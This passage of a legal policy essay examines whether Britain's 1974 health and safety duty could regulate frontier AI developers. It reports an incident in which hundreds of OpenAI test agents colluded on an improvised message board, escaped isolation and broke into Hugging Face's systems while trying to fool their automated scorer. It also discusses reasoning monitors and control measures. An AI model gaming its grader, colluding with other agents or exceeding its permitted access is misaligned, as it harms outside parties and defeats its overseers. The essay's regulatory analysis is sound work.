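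HSE expects employers' risk assessments for AI to also cover cyber security threats. It hopes that AI will eventually no longer be a novel risk and that employers will manage it like any other. Its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI, which might begin to fill the gap that the 2018 answer left. It also plans to study whether relying on AI affects people's performance in major-hazard industries, and to help introduce pesticide sprayers that use AI to identify their targets.

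These are all uses of AI in particular workplaces. HSE's published plans include no work on companies that train general-purpose models, or on how those models might affect the public. Local authorities enforce the 1974 Act in most offices, so HSE would not usually be the first to inspect an AI company's premises. It also has a policy of leaving consumer products to other regulators. Section 3 may therefore apply to some AI risks that no inspector is currently looking for.

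### Proposals for frontier AI

The new Labour government seemed ready to go further. In the King's Speech of July 2024 it promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models. In 2025 the researchers Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman proposed a regulator for frontier AI that, like HSE, would work from broad principles. Carnegie UK's objection to a new regulator has less force against this proposal, because a body that supervises a handful of developers is less likely to interfere with the regulators for medicine or finance than one responsible for AI in every sector.

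No bill had appeared by June 2026. That month, Lord Holmes called in the Lords for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" AI law (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). An outcomes-focused law would be much like the 1974 Act, which also sets goals.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a similar view on different grounds in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It found that big developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent dangers. It wanted responsibility to rest with those best placed to prevent harm. The Robens Committee had made much the same complaint about machine makers in 1972.

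As described in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the committee's plan also somewhat resembles the structure that Robens recommended. An AI Bill would contain broad principles, and codes of practice would supply the detail. Everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have to exercise due diligence, and how much would depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. Systems posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before use, similar to the licences Robens wanted for the most dangerous plants. However, the committee suggested the European Union's AI Act as a starting point for the scope of the due diligence duties.

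The Joint Committee on Human Rights departed from the 1974 approach by calling for outright bans, including one on very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm. It also wanted a single AI regulator, which Carnegie UK had opposed. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should set policy, monitor performance and have the "teeth" to enforce the rules (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)). The committee was also concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, most of which section 3 does not cover.

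The closest of these proposals to section 3 came on 18 November 2026, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). This Commons committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models but is not a regulator, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. The committee listed five approaches that might be needed together:

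- targeted laws on known risks;
- a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

The second of these resembles section 3 because it places a general duty on whoever creates the risk. But the committee's summary does not mention the 1974 Act or specify how strict the duty would be, whom it would protect or what would count as harm. A duty to prevent harm could just as well follow negligence law or the Online Safety Act, so the summary alone does not endorse section 3. The word "harm" also matters, because section 3 covers only health or safety. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are.

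The committee also identified ten gaps in the present system. Among them, Britain has no statutory access to frontier models, no power to halt their deployment and no mandatory reporting of incidents. Health and safety law has long let HSE inspectors enter workplaces and halt dangerous work, and it requires employers to report certain injuries and dangerous occurrences. Section 3 does none of this by itself, so a law that copied its duty would also have to copy the provisions that do. The 1974 Act is a poor guide to another of the gaps, redress for victims, because it rules out civil claims for breach of the general duties.

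The first item on the list was setting acceptable levels of risk from frontier AI. The committee thought the government should set these levels and answer to Parliament for them. Under the 1974 Act, by contrast, HSE publishes limits as guidelines, and a jury decides whether an employer did enough. The committee evidently did not think this approach suited frontier AI, though it may be a reasonable way to judge a case about a faulty crane.

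### The government's response

Ministers have so far preferred to regulate the use of AI. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered a question about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he replied that the great majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

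At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that he gave two reasons. Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but it is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety duty, because a developer could license all its training data and still build a dangerous model. Neither copyright law nor the shortage of energy and data centres protects people in Britain from models trained abroad.

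The government had two months to reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed with no commitments. If the same deadline applies to the business committee's report, a reply is due in January 2027.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took a more urgent tone on 30 November, when Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, questioned him before a committee of MPs. Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He set out four principles. Humans should be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report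 incidents rapidly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. Policy should aim to maximise the benefits of AI while keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

Byrne said that these echoed many of his committee's principles, and they match the gaps it identified in incident reporting and independent verification. None of them would place a general duty on developers to prevent harm. Burnham offered them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", which Britain will continue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

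## How a section 3 duty would work for a frontier AI developer

HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* tells inspectors to look for a duty-holder, a risk to the health or safety of a non-employee, and an undertaking that creates the risk. Frontier AI developers fit some of these criteria easily, and a new law could change the ones they fit badly.

### A developer based abroad

Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese. According to HSE's *Prosecution of foreign defendants*, a foreign company with a branch or place of business in the United Kingdom will generally be liable to prosecution. If it has neither, HSE has few ways to bring it to trial. A court can send a summons abroad, but the company is not legally obliged to answer it and can seldom be tried in its absence. Extradition applies only to individuals, and not to most of the common offences under the Act.

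The Act applies within Great Britain, so a prosecutor would have to tie the offence to something the developer did there, even if the developer has a London office. If a developer trains and tests its models in California and only sells access to them from London, section 3 probably covers the sales but not the training.

Section 84 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets ministers use an Order in Council, without a new Act, to apply the general duties to people, premises and work outside Great Britain, and to companies incorporated elsewhere. A 2013 Order already does this for offshore installations, pipelines, mines and wind energy, among other things. Using the power on a data centre in Texas would stretch it considerably, and HSE would still have trouble bringing the company to court.

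A new law could instead impose the duty on anyone who supplies a model in Britain, much as section 6 makes importers responsible for machines built abroad. A regulator could then stop the supply even if it could not act against the directors. Oli Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, accepts that Britain has limited power over American and Chinese companies, and that the power would work better against some harms than others. Britain can keep out a chatbot that is easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, for example, but not a virus that somebody abroad made with a model's help.

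### From training to customers' use

Training and testing almost certainly fall within a developer's undertaking under the existing Act. In *Octel* the House of Lords treated repairing a tank as part of running a chemical plant, and testing a model is at least as close to developing one. The same goes for internal use, such as having AI agents write the company's code. Section 3 applies even before a product goes on sale, which is useful because a model can endanger outsiders before its release.

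A developer's undertaking may overlap with its customer's, and much depends on what each controls. A developer that runs a model on its own servers controls the model and its filters, and can cut off access. The customer controls what it connects the model to. If a hospital lets a chatbot set drug doses unchecked, the hospital has plainly failed in its duty. If the developer knew that the model misread doses but did nothing about it, the developer also has a case to answer.

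An open-weight developer gives up this control when it publishes the model. But the decision to publish is still part of its undertaking, and the conviction in *C-T Aviation* shows that a company can be liable for a design it has already handed over. Whether the developer met its duty would therefore depend on what it did before publication, such as checking how easily a user could remove the safeguards. HSE's present policy would do little to support this duty, because HSE generally does not get involved after work has finished unless somebody has died or been seriously injured and a breach of section 3 looks like a probable cause or a significant factor. That policy is sensible for faulty plumbing, but a law for AI would need to require the checks before publication.

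Open weights also have safety benefits, which should be weighed against their risks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to use commercial models to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026. The models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

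### Who is exposed, and to what

Section 3 protects both the developer's customers and people in Britain who have never used AI. It is less clear whether the duty covers people in other countries, because the Act has territorial limits.

A bigger obstacle is that section 3 covers only risks to health or safety. Financial fraud, the theft of medical records and the mass circulation of fake videos before an election are not in themselves such risks. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers does count, because it puts patients in danger. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill themselves probably counts too, since ministers told Parliament in 1974 that "health" included mental health. HSE applies a similar distinction to poor workmanship, which comes under section 3 only if it has demonstrably compromised health or safety.

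Parliament could define harm more widely in a new law, but each addition would create difficulties. HSE can assign a monetary value to a death when it weighs a precaution, but there is no agreed value for a distorted election. A duty to prevent political harm would also revive the dispute about lawful speech that complicated the Online Safety Bill. Adding serious damage to computer systems and essential services to the definition would avoid most of these problems and cover the best-documented AI incident so far.

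### The Hugging Face break-in

The attack on Hugging Face came from AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

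Suppose OpenAI had run these tests in Britain. It is an employer, testing its own models on its own systems is part of its undertaking, and Hugging Face's staff and users are not its employees. No employee told the agents to attack anyone, but under *Chargot* the prosecution need only prove that the company failed to achieve the result the Act requires.

The prosecution would struggle to show a risk to health or safety. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and they injured nobody. The *Science Museum* case allows a prosecution for the possibility of danger, but where nobody has been injured the prosecution has to identify the danger. Its best argument would be that the same agents could have broken into something that lives depend on, such as a hospital. METR could offer little evidence for this, because its agreed scope excluded whether the agents would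 have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The defence would point out that the agents were looking for clues about a test, and that a hospital would have no such clues. On this evidence, a court might well find the danger to life hypothetical, as the court did in *Porter*.

If the prosecution got past that point, OpenAI would have a hard time showing that it had done everything reasonably practicable. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but had not run it on these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, though the July version might have done worse. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's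 normal instructions and software.

OpenAI could reply that it had to reduce the safeguards to find out what the models could do. That is a fair defence of leaving out the normal instructions, but not of leaving out the monitor, which can watch a test without affecting it. OpenAI could also say that the agents exploited flaws in its software that nobody knew about. But one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, so it could hardly argue the danger was unforeseeable.

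If a new law covered serious intrusions into other people's computers, the prosecution would not need to rely on the hypothetical hospital, and the trial would be about the monitor.

### Weighing a precaution when nobody knows the probability

Expensive safeguards against accidents that have never happened are much harder to judge than OpenAI's failure to switch on a monitor it already had. A safeguard might cost £50 million and protect against an event that would kill 1,000 people. At £2 million per death, the event would do £2 billion of harm. The safeguard is worth £20 million if it cuts the chance of the event by 1 in 100, but only £20,000 if it cuts the chance by 1 in 100,000.

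With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to £200 million in the first case, so the law requires the safeguard. In the second case the limit is £200,000, and it does not. The answer changes at this reduction in the chance:

£50 million ÷ (10 × 1,000 × £2 million) = 1/400

Using HSE's figure for the full cost to society of a fatal injury, £2,264,000, would not change either answer, but using a different factor might. HSE may accept a factor of only 1 or 2 where the risk is already low, and at 2 the developer could refuse the safeguard even in the first case. A developer that believes the risk is small can therefore argue for both a lower benefit and a lower factor.

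Chemical engineers have records of how often valves and pumps fail, but HSE still warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Nobody has such records for AI models escaping their developers' control or helping someone build a weapon. Two competent experts could honestly give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, which is the gap between the two cases above.

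HSE counts uncertainty against the duty-holder. It expects operators of major hazards to adopt measures that appear reasonable at first sight when the uncertainty is large or the worst case could kill many people. A plausible explanation of how the harm could happen can be enough to trigger the precautionary principle, even if the harm is unlikely. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* says that severity can matter more than probability, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A developer that could not rule out that the £50 million safeguard would reduce the risk by 1 in 400 would probably have to install it.

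When applied to human extinction, this reasoning can require almost any safeguard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, points out that if there is even a negligible chance of extinction, the severity appears to be infinite. It suggests that the British standard eases the problem, because a developer may stop once further precautions are grossly disproportionate, but that limit is still very high. At £2 million a life, cutting the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a billion is worth £16 million, so at a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £160 million on it.

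The limit on the duty has to come from the rule in *Porter* that a risk must be real and not fanciful, which is a matter of judgement. Developers have made it harder for themselves to argue that a risk is fanciful. Ritchie quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. His estimate is about AI in general and would not help a jury judge the value of any one safeguard, but having given it, he could not easily call the risk fanciful.

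Stricter wording would not remove the difficulty. The European Commission's draft AI Act called for reducing risks from high-risk systems "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that in practice the amount of risk society bears would then depend on a vaguely defined "state of the art". It prefers the reasonably practicable standard because that standard makes people weigh costs and benefits openly. This is a good reason to prefer it where the risks can be estimated, but where they can't, a court applying either standard will probably ask what careful developers do.

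### Vagueness, expertise and timing

Developers might object that they could not know what the law required until a jury decided, with hindsight, after a disaster. Codes and recognised good practice deal with most of this problem in older industries, but they would help less in AI, where many safety practices are new. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on the reasonably practicable standard, more than twenty years after first publishing them. But some of HSE's existing rules would carry over to AI. A measure that is standard for new plants may not be reasonably practicable on an old one, so a developer would not necessarily have to retrain a released model whenever methods improved. A developer could also protect itself against hindsight by recording, before each decision, what it knew and why it rejected further precautions.

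Another objection is that the regulator would know less than the companies it inspects. More funding would help, and HSE's spending gives some idea of the cost: in 2001 it was using about a quarter of its resources to find out about risks. Ritchie wants a new specialist body because the AI Security Institute can warn a developer but cannot make it act. He would keep the two bodies separate and restrict what they share, so that developers remain frank with the Institute. A general duty is also easier for a weak regulator to manage than a rulebook, since judging one company's safety plan is easier than writing a plan for the whole industry.

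The objection about timing is harder to answer. No fine can undo a catastrophe, and the damage might exceed everything the company owns. HSE can prosecute for exposure to risk and issue prohibition notices before anyone comes to harm, but an inspector has to know about the danger first. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, so an inspector who depended on OpenAI for information would have arrived more than a week after the agents got in.

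### What Britain adds for chemical plants and reactors

British law adds specific duties to the general one where a single accident could kill many people. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999*, replaced in 2015, required operators of major chemical sites to "take all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to keep a written policy for doing so. According to Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Control of Major Accidents*, operators do not need consent, but they must demonstrate in a safety report how they manage safety. HSE's specialists assess these reports and discuss further precautions with the operator.

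Nuclear operators need a licence, so the regulator can refuse a design. HSE has said that its inspectors would not have licensed the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because of what could happen in the core when the cooling water turned to steam. Under section 3 alone, HSE has to discover a problem before it can act on it. An operator that must submit a safety report has to explain the hazard before an inspector asks, and one that needs a licence also has to wait for permission. HSE's *Provision of public assurance that major hazards are properly controlled* reported that members of the public wanted independent experts to inspect major hazards frequently, sometimes without warning.

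A model that could help someone start a pandemic has more in common with a nuclear reactor than with an ordinary office. If Parliament gave frontier AI a section 3 duty and nothing else, it would be regulating such a model more lightly than a large chemical store. Parliament could add safety reports for the most capable models and licences for the few that might cause a catastrophe. Unlike a company storing chemicals, which knows what it has, an AI developer may not learn what a model can do until after training it. The regulator would therefore have to require tests during training, not just before release.

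Neither kind of regime settles whether an activity is worth the risk. HSE confined itself to the safeguards at nuclear power stations and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the dangers. A safety regulator for AI would be in the same position if a company proposed to build superintelligence.

### Principles, rules and proof of compliance

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. Rules are clearer and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and adding more rules over time. It says this approach depends on several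 assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have different incentives from the public. Anyone who rejects those assumptions may want more rules from the start.

OpenAI's experience fits both of those assumptions. It had invented a useful monitor but had not used it where it was needed. By August 2026 it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A regulator could make that a rule for every developer fairly soon, but it could not yet write a rule on how to train agents that never try to cheat, so a general duty would have to cover such training for now.

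Developers would also need to show that they had met the duty, most obviously with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that developers already make part of such a case in system cards, the documents they publish about their models, for example by giving evidence that a model will not help with chemical or biological weapons. Under a section 3 duty, the developer would bear the burden of proving that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, so its safety case would also have to explain why it had rejected further safeguards.

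For a test like OpenAI's, the developer might claim that its agents could not harm outsiders. It could support the claim with the results of independent experts' attempts to break the isolation, the monitor's detection rate, and the time staff need to stop a run. When one of its most severe alerts occurs, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inspector could check this with a drill. Evidence about the isolation alone would not be enough, because OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before July and the agents still got out.

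Risk thresholds would define how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws on nuclear and industrial safety literature, but HSE's existing limits do not transfer well to frontier AI. If a model exposed all of Britain's roughly 69 million people to a yearly risk of death just below the public limit of 1 in 10,000, about 6,900 would die in an average year. A threshold for frontier AI would have to limit the chance of killing many people at once, and nobody can yet measure that chance with much confidence.

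OpenAI's monitoring rule instead uses a capability threshold, applying once a model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Inspectors can check a capability threshold by testing the model, but the results do not measure the remaining risk. If the government set the acceptable level of risk, as the Commons business committee wants, developers could keep using capability thresholds day to day. They would have to explain in their safety cases why a model below a given threshold, or above it with certain safeguards, stays within the government's limit.
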